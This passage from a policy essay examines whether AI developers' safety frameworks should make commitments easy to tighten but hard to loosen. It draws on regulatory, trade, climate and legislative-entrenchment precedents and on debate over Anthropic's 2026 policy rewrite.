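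A company can also choose to wait for approval before strengthening a warning. In 2008 Merck asked the FDA to approve a warning about a type of thigh fracture for Fosamax, its osteoporosis drug. The FDA rejected the wording, and Merck later used the rejection as a defence when patients sued. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court said that this defence works only if the company fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA then made clear that it would not approve the warning. Otherwise a company could submit a badly explained proposal and benefit from its rejection.

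### Nuclear plants, where new requirements need proof

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American nuclear power plants and can order changes to existing ones. Its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, makes such changes harder to impose. A backfit is a change to a plant's design, equipment, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended requirement, or from a new staff interpretation of an existing one. Under the version of the rule adopted in 1988, the Commission could require a backfit only if an analysis showed that it would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase would justify the cost.

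The rule responds to a different worry from the one behind the appliance ban. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Commission imposed many new requirements on existing plants. A regulator may ask for too much, because it does not pay for the equipment it orders and the public will blame it for the next accident. Owners have also built plants at great expense to meet the rules of the time. Piecemeal changes can even reduce safety, if they distract staff or if new equipment interferes with old.

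The Commission must require a change regardless of cost, though, when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the legal minimum level of safety for every plant. The same applies when the Commission redefines what counts as adequate, or when a plant doesn't comply with its licence or existing rules.

If a new valve costs $10 million and the Commission values the extra safety at $6 million, the Commission cannot require the valve as an improvement. But if it finds that the plant is not adequately safe without the valve, it must require the valve, even if the cost is $100 million.

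This exception came out of a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, against an earlier version of the rule. That version left it unclear whether the Commission could consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in 1987, holding that the Commission may weigh costs only for safety beyond the adequate level. The Commission rewrote the rule, and the same court upheld the new text in 1989.

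Classification matters because a requirement that falls under one of the exceptions skips the cost test. In 2015 the Commission's staff told Exelon, an electricity company, to make changes at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, and classed this as compliance with existing rules. Exelon appealed within the agency, arguing that the staff had accepted the same safety analysis years earlier. In 2016 the agency's senior manager agreed with the company. The staff had changed its interpretation of the rules, and the backfit rule covers such changes.

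After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission also exempted one of its own orders from the backfit rule. The order required plants to install better instruments for monitoring the water in the pools that hold spent fuel. The instruments may well have been a good idea, but owners who had relied on the rule learned that the Commission could set it aside.

### The four rules compared

| | Appliance standards | Water permits | Drug warnings | Nuclear backfits |
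|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change that is harder to make | Loosening | Loosening | Loosening | Tightening |
| Who is bound | Department of Energy | EPA and state permit writers | The drug's maker | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Who classifies a change | The department, then the courts | The permit writer, then the courts | The maker first, then the FDA | Commission staff, with appeals inside the agency, then the courts |
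| How measurable | A number for each class of product | Amounts or concentrations of a pollutant | Wording, though the direction is usually clear | "Substantial" and "adequate" call for judgment |
| Who can sue | Anyone the rule adversely affects, within 60 days; anyone can also sue a manufacturer that violates a standard | People affected by a permit; citizens can also sue polluters over its limits | Patients, under state law, mostly against brand-name makers | Plant owners and others whom a final Commission decision harms |

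The appliance rule is the easiest of the four to measure, but the department still tried to avoid it. Nobody in *Abraham* disputed that an efficiency rating of 12 is lower than one of 13. The department argued about when the ban began to apply, and later about which machines a standard covered and which level counted as the baseline. A capability threshold written in ordinary words leaves more room for such arguments than an efficiency rating does.

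Who could sue had a large effect on the outcomes. Environmental groups and states sued to enforce the appliance ban against a department that wanted to escape it, and the judges would not let the department define its own limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's exemption for the pool instruments burdened only plant owners. If the commission refuses to order a safety measure, members of the public can petition it to act, but courts will generally not review the refusal.

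Only the drug rule binds a company that writes its own text, and even then the FDA approves most of the wording. An AI developer doesn't have to convince any such agency before it weakens a safeguard. Drug injuries also happen one patient at a time, so Levine's lawyers could show a jury a long record of similar cases that should have prompted a stronger warning. AI safety frameworks address disasters that may have no such record before the first one happens, so a developer can't rely on lawsuits to learn when a safeguard is too weak.

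## Mistaken rules that are hard to relax, and weaker promises at the start

The American ban on weakening appliance standards has no exception for mistakes. If the Department of Energy sets a limit too strictly, only Congress can relax it. Any rule that makes loosening hard will sometimes keep a mistake like this in place. A company that expects to be stuck with its mistakes may promise less at the start.

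### How mistakes accumulate

In the model of a seven-member board, a warranted relaxation passes by simple majority 87 percent of the time and takes an average of 1.1 proposals. If the rule requires six votes, it passes 33 percent of the time and takes an average of 3.0 proposals. Anthropic has revised its policy about once every four months. If a company revised its policy at that pace and proposed the relaxation each time, it would correct the mistake on average within three weeks of its first attempt under a simple majority, but would take almost nine months if it needed six votes.

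Mistaken rules get in much more easily. Suppose the company's safety officer can add a rule by signature and adds ten a year. The officer judges as well as a director does, and three of the ten are mistakes. Once a year the board votes on whether to drop each mistaken rule. The table shows how many mistakes stay in force, first if the directors judge each one afresh every year, then if the board's refusal to drop a rule is final. The last column shows what the company gets in return.

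| Votes needed to relax a rule | Mistaken rules in force in the long run, with fresh votes | Mistaken rules after ten years, if a refusal is final | Chance that a sound rule survives ten yearly attempts to relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.4 | 4 | 26% |
| 5 of 7 | 1.6 | 11 | 75% |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 20 | 96% |

The policy becomes stricter in every row, and does so much faster when relaxing a rule takes six votes. Requiring five votes looks like a fair compromise in this model because it protects most sound rules and leaves only one or two mistakes in force, provided the directors are willing to change their minds.

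One unnecessary safeguard usually harms society much less than a badly mistaken decision to relax a rule. But twenty unnecessary rules all take up the same safety staff's time, and that buildup can make the company less safe.

### The three-month evaluation cadence

For example, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required comprehensive assessments every three months. That schedule crowded out better testing, and the company lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024.

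If a comprehensive assessment takes a team six weeks, for example, four a year take 24 weeks and two take 12. With only two, the team can spend the other 12 weeks making the tests harder to pass by luck or to fail through clumsy prompting. So although the three-month rule looked more careful, it may have left Anthropic knowing less about its models.

The rule stood for 13 months. An item-by-item test would have counted the change as a loosening, and a six-vote requirement could have kept the rule in place for most of another year.

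Anthropic has withdrawn other early rules because they were more precise than the science behind them. The first policy required testing to leave a sixfold buffer before a model became dangerous. Version 2.0 dropped the number because the company did not think anyone could yet say how large the buffer should be. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities had not arrived in neat levels. All these rules were written when nobody had much experience of running such a policy, and a company's earliest commitments are probably the most likely to need correcting.

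### Ways to remove a mistake

A drafter can include ways to relax mistaken rules, but each one also returns some discretion to the decision-maker whose bias the one-way rule was meant to check.

With an expiry date, a new tightening lapses after, say, 18 months unless the board renews it by ordinary vote. In the seven-member model, the board would renew 87 percent of sound tightenings and only 13 percent of mistaken ones. But an expiry date also lets the company loosen a commitment by doing nothing, and directors who share an interest in a launch may not hold the renewal vote. Repeated expiry is worse, because only about half of the sound tightenings would survive five renewals. A tightening should therefore expire at most once, and the slow procedure should protect it after it is renewed. The drafter could also let the safety officer renew a rule alone, though an officer who added a mistaken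 rule will probably renew it.

(Expiry works the other way in Aarne and Petrie's design for AI chips, where a chip without a fresh update falls back to stricter rules. What the parties fall back to matters more than the date.)

A scheduled review puts each commitment on the board's agenda at a fixed time without changing the number of votes needed to relax it. It also gives the company more chances to propose a relaxation. If relaxing a commitment takes six votes, and each director has a 30 percent chance of backing an unwarranted relaxation at each yearly review, the chance that it passes at least once in ten years is 4 percent when directors judge independently and 97 percent when they always vote as a bloc.

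The timing of a review matters too. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. The company learns most about its thresholds at that point, but that is also when the new safeguards begin to cost money. Scheduling reviews by calendar date, independently of any model, would be safer.

An exception for new evidence, like the one in the water-permit rules, lets the company relax a commitment once it learns something that would have justified a weaker one from the start. The evaluation cadence would have qualified, because the teams had seen for a year how the three-month rule affected their work. Misuse filters for biology probably would not qualify. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high,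 despite much effort and a large randomised trial whose results were still to come. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is low, so the filters would stay, perhaps for years.

The exception gives the company back control over the evidence, since the company chooses which experiments to run. Suppose each experiment has a 5 percent chance of making a dangerous model look safe by accident. A company that runs ten of them has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one such result, and it could present only that one to the board. This would be harder if the company had to describe each experiment to an outside reviewer before running it and then report them all.

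The last option is to let the company replace a safeguard with an equally protective one. Anthropic's promise on its ASL-3 protections already allows this: the specifics can change as long as the protections stay at least as robust. This gives the company back the power to decide what counts as equally protective, which can be hard to judge.

The evaluation cadence is a good test case. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability at a random time between two assessments. On average, half an interval passes before the next assessment, and each assessment that misses the ability adds a whole interval. If a thorough six-monthly assessment catches the ability 80 percent of the time, it misses 0.25 times on average, and the company learns of the danger after 3 + 6 × 0.25 = 4.5 months. A hurried quarterly assessment that catches it 50 percent of the time does equally well, at 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 4.5 months.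 If the quarterly assessment catches it 65 percent of the time, the company learns after about 3 months, so the longer interval gives less protection.

So the two schedules are equal only for certain catch rates, and the changelog does not report any. Anthropic may have known roughly how good its tests were, but readers had to trust it.

### The ratchet effect in planned economies

Economists call the practice of using current performance to set future targets the ratchet principle. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described it as an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise that does better this year earns a higher reward now but faces a harder target later, so it has to weigh one against the other.

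The standard example, described in Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, is the Soviet factory. A factory that met or exceeded its plan received a higher target for the following years, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort. Suppose a manager earns 10 roubles for each unit above the target and needs at least 6 roubles to make up for the extra effort. The unit is worth making. But if the planner responds by raising next year's target by half a unit, the manager also loses 5 roubles of next year's bonus, so making the unit leaves the manager 1 rouble worse off.

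Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that the firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce, so the planner cannot simply set the right target. AI developers likewise know more than outsiders about how much security or filtering they could manage.

A one-way amendment rule works slightly differently, because the company raises its own target instead of having a planner raise it. The company cannot easily lower the target afterward, so its incentive to hold back arises when it decides whether to make the promise.

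For example, a company might consider promising a safeguard. If all goes as expected, the promise will be worth 2 units in trust and reputation. There is a 20 percent chance that the safeguard will prove unworkable, in which case the company will lose 10 units by keeping the promise.

- If the company can always withdraw the promise for free, the promise is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the company makes it.
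- If it can never withdraw, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The promise is worth −0.4, and the company says nothing.
- If it can withdraw in a third of the bad cases, as with one attempt under a six-vote rule, the promise is worth about 0.3, and the company still makes it.

A flat ban on loosening therefore discourages promises that companies would still make if they had a slow but usable exit. The example slightly understates the case for the ban, though. People won't put much trust in a promise they know a company can freely withdraw, so the promise probably wouldn't be worth 2 in the first case.

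### Tariff ceilings at the World Trade Organization

Governments have had a one-way rule on tariffs for decades. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can promise a maximum tariff on a product, called the "bound" rate. It can lower the tariff it actually charges, the applied rate, whenever it likes. To go above the bound rate, it has to negotiate with the trading partners most affected and usually offer them lower tariffs on something else.

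Many governments commit to a maximum, or "bound", tariff that is higher than the one they apply, which leaves them room to raise it. A country that applies a tariff of 12 percent and has bound it at 40 can raise it to 40 immediately, without anyone's permission. Trade Treasury Payments' *Bound tariff vs applied tariffs in developed vs developing countries* reports that African economies often have significant gaps between the two rates.

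Some governments have promised very little. According to the same article, Morocco applies an average tariff of 12.3 percent and has bound all its products, while Cameroon applies 17.9 percent and has bound only 0.2 percent of its products. The 0.2 percent presumably leaves out farm goods, since binding commitments in principle cover all of them, according to the WTO's *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025). For nearly all other goods, Cameroon has no tariff ceiling to negotiate. This is why the WTO warns against comparing bound with applied averages unless a country has bound all its products.

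Countries may have set their tariff ceilings well above the tariffs they now charge because they could not retreat from a stricter promise. But most members' commitments go back to the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that ended in 1994, so some of the gaps may come from later tariff cuts. A country that bound its tariff at 40 percent when it charged 38, and has since cut it to 12, made a serious promise and then did better than it had promised. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing each bound rate with the tariff in force on the day the country bound it.

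A high tariff ceiling also has some value. An exporter selling to a country with a 40 percent ceiling knows the highest tariff it could face. An AI developer could offer a similar assurance by committing to a minimum standard below its current practice.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries write their own climate pledges, called nationally determined contributions, which they submit every five years. Under Article 4(3), each new pledge is to go beyond the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. Article 4(11) lets a country adjust its existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but does not mention adjusting it downwards.

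Lawyers disagree about what that silence means. The question became urgent in 2017, when the new American administration was considering staying in the agreement with a weaker pledge. An article on Resilience, an environmental website, called the view that the United States could lawfully do this the "permissive interpretation" and suggested it was becoming the dominant view. Todd Stern, who had been President Obama's climate envoy, said the agreement stopped short of legally barring countries from moderating their pledges. Laurence Tubiana, France's representative for the Paris talks, wrote that the United States "CAN legally downsize" its pledge "but politically they should not".

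The permissive reading is that countries may lower their pledges, because Article 4(11) permits upward changes but does not forbid downward ones. A United Nations note on the agreement also explains that countries have no legal duty to achieve their pledges, so it would be odd to infer a ban on lowering them. The argument against this reading is that a clause expressly allowing upward changes would be nearly pointless if countries could also make downward ones. Voigt, Sauter and colleagues (2025) argue that the phrase "highest possible ambition" is itself a legal requirement, so a country does not have complete discretion over how much to pledge.

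The International Court of Justice strengthened that side in an advisory opinion of July 2025. Rajamani, an Oxford professor of international environmental law, considers the opinion a robust reframing of the duty to cut emissions. She adds that countries still largely decide their own contributions, which may weaken the opinion's practical effect.

Even where everyone accepts that pledges should only get stronger, a country can choose a measure that makes its pledges easy to strengthen. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* argues that because each country can pick its own metric and baseline, its absolute limit on emissions can become looser from one pledge to the next. The main example is India's pledge for 2035, which satisfies the text of the Paris Agreement because it raises all three of the country's numerical targets.

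Suppose a country pledges to emit at most 1 tonne per unit of economic output in 2030, when output will be 100 units, and at most 0.9 tonnes per unit in 2035, when output will be 135 units. The second pledge is 10 percent stricter per unit, but it allows total emissions to rise from 100 tonnes to 121.5. Similarly, an AI developer could promise to spend a rising number of staff hours on testing while its number of models grows faster, so that the hours per model fall.

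The Paris Agreement's drafters accepted weak duties in exchange for a rule against lowering pledges. A country gives up little by making a pledge that it must not lower but has no duty to achieve. The one-way rule did not necessarily cause this weakness, because negotiators had other reasons to avoid binding targets, including the troubles of the Kyoto Protocol, which had imposed limits from the top down.

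### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

The most direct evidence that AI developers would respond this way comes from Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. He said he had always thought of the first policy as a version to improve on, and was frustrated that many people saw any relaxation as dishonourable. He said that if he had seen later changes that way too, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first design.

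He argues more broadly that a rigid commitment helps prevent wrong choices later only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well. Otherwise, it makes the right choice harder. A safeguard that takes a lot of work and adds little safety can pull conscientious staff away from more important tasks. People who find it unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and eventually turn against safety policies in general.

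In security, for example, he says the old policy concentrated effort on stopping the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave the company's systems. He worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that protect against many kinds of attack.

Karnofsky wants changes judged on their merits, without a presumption against loosening. Outsiders often can't tell a good relaxation from a bad one, and the company, which can, has a stake in the answer. His approach would be ideal if outsiders could tell the difference. He accepts that there should be some friction, but less than he faced. The new policy appeared a year after he first pushed for it in February 2025, even though the formal amendment procedure was light.

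That year also suggests that people's expectations can make a policy hard to change even without a formal one-way rule. A written rule might even help, because it would state in advance which conditions justify relaxing the policy. A company that met those conditions could relax its commitment without breaking its word.

In 2023 METR proposed something like this. Its escape clause would let a company continue developing its models if other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways to prevent them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the clause relied too heavily on capability tests. Companies may spend a long time unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high, so they might never reach the point of raising a public alarm.

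He also rejected the idea of writing version 3.0 and holding it back until Anthropic needed the clause. Teams would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and he feared that if Anthropic invoked the clause quietly, other developers would conclude that commitments can be scrapped once they become inconvenient. The first objection is a good one. Publishing the conditions early would answer much of the second, since outsiders could then check whether the company had met them.

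The rewrite also makes some promises weaker for fear of regretting stronger ones. Anthropic committed to outside review of its Risk Reports only for models at its very high threshold for automated research. Karnofsky explained that outside review was untested and that a suitable reviewer might not be available, so he preferred a commitment that took effect late to one the company might regret. He thought the threshold would ideally be somewhat lower. Anthropic still planned to have outsiders review its reports as soon as possible, starting with the current one, so it intended to do more than it had promised, much as a country may charge a tariff below its bound rate.

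Two months later Anthropic narrowed the gap by giving the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review. A company can start with a cautious promise and strengthen it after gaining some experience, as long as tightening stays easy.

### Promises that people relied on

In GovAI's assessment, Williams and Freund reached a similar conclusion to Karnofsky's, but with less enthusiasm. They thought that openly dropping the promise and adding other measures was better than pausing or using the escape clause. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

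They also noticed that the new policy starts with weaker safeguards. The old one started with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if competitors did not keep up. Under the new one, safeguards rise if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. They thought the company could still have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. A company can be fairly sure of keeping such promises, so a one-way rule should not deter it from making them.

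Mowshowitz replied on behalf of people who had believed the original promise. He was glad that Anthropic had admitted it would not keep the promise, and he didn't ask the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argued that someone who breaks a promise for good reasons should still face consequences for breaking it. In his view, the anger Karnofsky complained about was what had enforced the commitments. He called goals without commitments "weak precommitment devices" for a company that later decides not to pursue them.

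People seem to have relied considerably on the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company's future decisions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, says staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to regulation.

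Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He doubted that it had made regulation less likely, since its purpose was to show lawmakers that such commitments could work. He conceded that early statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He said many staff could see discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before outsiders learned that Anthropic would drop the central promise.

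Habryka and Karnofsky disagree about much of this, but both think Anthropic's first policy promised too much. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and said the company should never have published it. If they are right, a rule that made Anthropic promise less in 2023 would have helped people who were choosing an employer or deciding how hard to press for a law, because they would have known what to expect from the company.

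The loss is greater where a company leaves out an ambitious goal that it could have reached. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's filters resist jailbreaks much better than they would have without something like the RSP, because a public goal made many busy teams cooperate. Nobody could be sure in advance that the goal was achievable. (Habryka doubts that the filters achieve much. He thinks roughly ten hours of effort still defeats any model, although he says he has spent only about five hours on the question.)

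A company could keep such goals in a separate document that it can revise freely, and use the one-way rule only for safeguards it already has. Protecting each goal as soon as a team reaches it would recreate the Soviet manager's problem, because the team would know that every success becomes a permanent obligation. If a team builds a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attacks, the company could instead protect a standard of 95, which would give the team some room for bad months and less reason to hide how well the filter works.

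### Evidence that a rule had weakened a promise

None of this shows how much a one-way rule would weaken an AI developer's first commitments. Karnofsky's remark is useful because he was there, but he made it while defending a relaxation, and he was reacting to public criticism rather than to a formal rule.

Company drafts would be the best evidence that a one-way clause leads to weaker initial promises. If a company added the clause to a draft of its commitments and the next draft changed "will" to "aim to" in several places, the clause would be the likely cause, especially if staff had said so in comments. Companies rarely publish drafts, but an outside reviewer could ask to see them.

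If a company applied the one-way rule to only some of its commitments, a researcher could also measure how far each commitment fell short of the company's existing practice on the day the policy took effect. For example, if the company's filters stopped 99 percent of attacks and it promised 90 percent, the gap would be 9 percentage points. Larger gaps among the commitments under the rule would suggest that the rule had made the company cautious, though the company might also have chosen to apply the rule to commitments it was already cautious about. Gaps that appeared only later would be weak evidence, for the same reason that today's tariff gaps are.

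Researchers on executive pay have struggled with a related problem. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study in *Management Science*, uses a model to show that earlier tests can find a ratchet effect where none exists. It proposes testing instead whether managers find their targets harder after performing well, and does this with nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. A developer could similarly ask its security and safeguards staff each year how hard they expect each commitment to be to keep. If they rated new commitments as noticeably easier after the company adopted a one-way rule, while their budget and the models' abilities had changed little, the rule would probably have led the company to promise less.

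## Whether a one-way rule can bind the body that wrote it

A company usually puts its amendment rule in the same document as the commitments the rule protects, and the board that adopted the document can change both. Suppose a board of seven decides ordinary business by four votes, but its safety framework requires six votes to loosen a commitment. Four directors who want to raise a capability threshold can delete the six-vote clause as ordinary business, then raise the threshold by four votes at the same meeting.

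The clause still adds a step, but a small one. In the model of independent directors, an unwarranted relaxation gets at least four votes 12.6 percent of the time. If the directors judged the relaxation and the deletion of the six-vote requirement separately, both would pass only 1.6 percent of the time. But a director who wants the relaxation has the same reason to vote for the deletion, so both would pass close to 12.6 percent of the time. If the board could not delete the requirement, an unwarranted relaxation would pass 0.4 percent of the time.

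### Clauses that protect themselves

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, show how a simple majority can get around a supermajority rule. In their example, a legislature bans bicycles from a park and adds a clause that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. A later simple majority can repeal the clause and then the ban. A second clause protecting the first would have the same weakness, and so on without end. The legislature can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds majority to change either the ban or the clause itself, because a simple majority then can't repeal the clause first.

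Under New Zealand's Electoral Act, Parliament can change some electoral rules, such as the voting age, only with the support of three quarters of all MPs or approval in a referendum, but a simple majority could repeal the section that requires this.

One United States Senate rule requires sixty votes to end debate on most matters, and another keeps all the rules in force until the Senate changes them by the procedure they lay down. Posner and Vermeule reported in 2002 that later Senates had obeyed these rules. In 2013, however, a simple majority voted to interpret the first rule as no longer requiring sixty votes for most nominations, and in 2017 another majority did the same for Supreme Court nominations. Neither vote changed the rule's text, so the protection against amendment did not prevent them.

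A majority can also evade a self-protecting clause. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that orders the park police to ignore cyclists, or closes the park and reopens it as a "recreational area". They regard this as an ordinary problem of interpretation, since judges often have to decide whether someone has evaded a law. A company has no such judge for its framework, so if the board replaced the document with one under another title, the company's own staff would decide whether the old clause still applied.

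American law also has a weaker device that a company could easily copy. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, provides that a later law can override it only if that law says so expressly. Congress can still repeal the act by simple majority. A company could likewise provide that no later policy or announcement weakens the framework unless it names the clause it weakens. Four directors could still loosen a commitment, but they would have to leave a record of it.

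### The dispute over binding successors

Lawyers have long held that one legislature may not bind the next, so a later law prevails over an earlier one, however carefully the earlier one was drafted to prevent changes. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court held that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat even though an earlier law had "permanently established" it at Canfield.

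Posner and Vermeule want to abandon the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They argue that a government with this power could borrow more cheaply, because lenders would know that a simple majority could not repudiate the debt. Legislators who expect to give in to local pressure later could also protect themselves in advance.

Critics reply that a current majority of voters should be able to get its way, whatever an earlier majority wanted. Posner and Vermeule return to the park example. A legislature that dislikes cyclists could replace the smooth paths with gravel, and a later majority would have to pay to restore them. They argue that since nobody thinks this is unconstitutional, nobody should object to a voting rule with the same effect. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a later majority could remove the gravel with money it controls but would need its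 opponents' votes to satisfy the voting rule.

The legal scholar Julian Eule saw Congress as an agent whose authority lasts only until the next election. Posner and Vermeule point out that a corporate board is also an agent, yet it signs contracts that outlast its members. They also reject the objection that a bad law does more harm when it is entrenched, because legislatures can already do lasting damage in other ways, such as selling public land too cheaply.

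Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) continued the argument with a reply, *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Other critics have argued that the original meaning of the Constitution forbids entrenchment. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, thought that legal scholars had made little progress in reconciling stable law with the wishes of democratic majorities.

Posner and Vermeule argue that an entrenched law binds a later legislature, but they leave open whether courts should enforce it. Enforcement is the harder problem for a company, because a board can agree that its own rule binds it and still break the rule if nobody can stop it.

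### The EU's AI Act and the postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. Under Article 7(3), the European Commission, the EU's executive, may remove a use from the list only if it no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. Article 6(8) sets a similar condition for changing the grounds on which a listed system can escape the high-risk label. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such a change by objecting within three months.

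Both articles bind the Commission but not the legislature. In July 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the act through their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the first deadline.

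The legislature had a substantive reason for the changes, since the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The preamble also presents the changes as simplification "without reducing the level of protection".

Under an item-by-item test, the postponement would still count as a loosening, and its effect may outlast the delay. Systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly, except those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A company that first sells a hiring tool in October 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale.

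The Omnibus also tightened the act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It gave the Commission a new power to limit some duties where other EU product law protects people equally well, provided overall protection does not fall. So the legislature imposed another non-regression test on the Commission in the same text that postponed the main duties.

Whether a supermajority rule would have blocked the change depends on how the rule counted abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), 423 members voted for the change and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Those in favor made up 88 percent of the members who voted for or against, but only about 59 percent of the 720 seats, so a rule requiring two thirds of all members would have blocked it.

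### French beet growers and the non-regression principle

In 2016 France added a principle of non-regression to its Environmental Code. Under this principle, environmental protection may only improve, in the light of current scientific and technical knowledge. The same law banned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, from September 2018.

Sugar beet growers had relied on these insecticides against aphids, which spread a damaging virus. The alternatives then became less effective, according to a summary by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament. In August 2020 the ecology minister, Barbara Pompili, who had defended the 2016 law in parliament, announced a bill to let beet growers use the insecticides again for a limited time. In the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 05 octobre 2020* (2020), one supporter said the bill was "in no way" a renunciation, since 92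 percent of the former uses already had substitutes.

Opposition members challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. In December 2020 the Conseil upheld the whole text. *Loi réintroduisant les néonicotinoïdes* (Grimonprez and Bouchema, 2020) reports that it accepted a reason of general interest as justification for limiting the right to a balanced environment. The non-regression principle could not protect the ban because the principle was set out in an ordinary law, and parliament can depart from one ordinary law by passing another.

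The principle has bound the government, which ranks below parliament. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, used it to strike down part of a decree that exempted some sports and leisure facilities from environmental assessment.

Law that ranks above the French parliament also constrained it more effectively. In March 2021 an urgent-applications judge at the Conseil d'État (2021) left that year's exemption in place, partly because EU law allows temporary exemptions. But in January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such exemptions could not cover seeds treated with products the EU had expressly banned, and France gave up its exemption for that year. In 2025 French legislators tried again with an exemption that was not limited to one crop or a fixed period. The Écologiste, LFI and GDR parliamentary groups challenged it, again arguing non-regression. The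 Conseil constitutionnel struck the exemption down, but it relied on the Charter for the Environment, which has constitutional rank.

### New Zealand's 60 percent clause

In November 2022 New Zealand's Parliament was debating the Three Waters bill, which would reorganise water services. Eugenie Sage, a Green MP, proposed a clause that would require the votes of 60 percent of MPs, or 72 of 120 instead of 61, to undo the bill's rule that water services stay in public ownership. The governing Labour Party supported the clause.

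Labour and the Greens together held about 62 percent of the seats, so they could meet a 60 percent threshold but not the 75 percent that protects electoral law. SunLive's *Three waters* reports a warning from constitutional lawyers such as Dean Knight that any government could then entrench policies at whatever majority it had. A government with 56 percent of the seats might entrench its favourite policy at 55 percent.

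In a letter to the minister, the New Zealand Law Society called the clause "constitutionally objectionable" (Newshub, *Law Society writes to Nanaia Mahuta urging she drop constitutionally objectionable clause*, 2022). It accepted entrenchment for electoral law, which protects democracy, but considered ownership of water services "widely debated policy". According to its *NZLS Statement on the Water Services Entities Bill*, Parliaments had by convention reserved entrenchment for significant constitutional matters. Chris Hipkins, who managed the government's business in Parliament, called the clause a mistake. On 6 December the minister moved to delete it, and it never became law.

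Removing the 60 percent clause also avoided a later conflict. In February 2024 a new governing coalition with about 55 percent of the seats repealed the whole water scheme. If the clause had remained, the coalition would have had to find more votes or defy it. The ACT Party had warned in *Three waters entrenchment on dangerous constitutional ground* that the courts would then have to choose between the rules of different Parliaments.

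### Authors and subordinates

These cases suggest that a one-way rule binds subordinate bodies more reliably than the body that wrote it. The EU legislature and the French parliament both loosened their own rules while the same kind of test still bound the executives below them. The American ban on weaker appliance standards fits this pattern because it binds the Department of Energy but not Congress.

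The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because researchers will mostly find cases where non-regression principles failed. When a legislature decides against loosening a rule because of such a principle, nobody passes a law or brings a case.

Some legislatures have also kept their own rules for a long time. New Zealand's three-quarters requirement for changing electoral law has lasted since 1956, even though a simple majority could have removed it. Posner and Vermeule cite the laws that united England with Scotland and Great Britain with Ireland, which were written to be permanent and lasted for generations before later Parliaments overrode parts of them. These rules set the basic terms on which rivals shared power, and each side could expect to need their protection one day. A company's directors have no such rivals, though they may still fear public anger, which by Karnofsky's account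 helped to slow Anthropic's 2026 rewrite but did not stop it.

### What could stand above a company's board

To make a one-way rule bind the board that wrote it, a company has to give someone else control over the amendment clause. Levinson and Sachs (2015) treat moving a decision to another body, such as a court, an agency or an international institution, as a form of entrenchment in its own right.

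A company could put the clause in a document that only its shareholders can change, such as its corporate charter. But shareholders also profit from an early launch, and they may include the founders who sit on the board.

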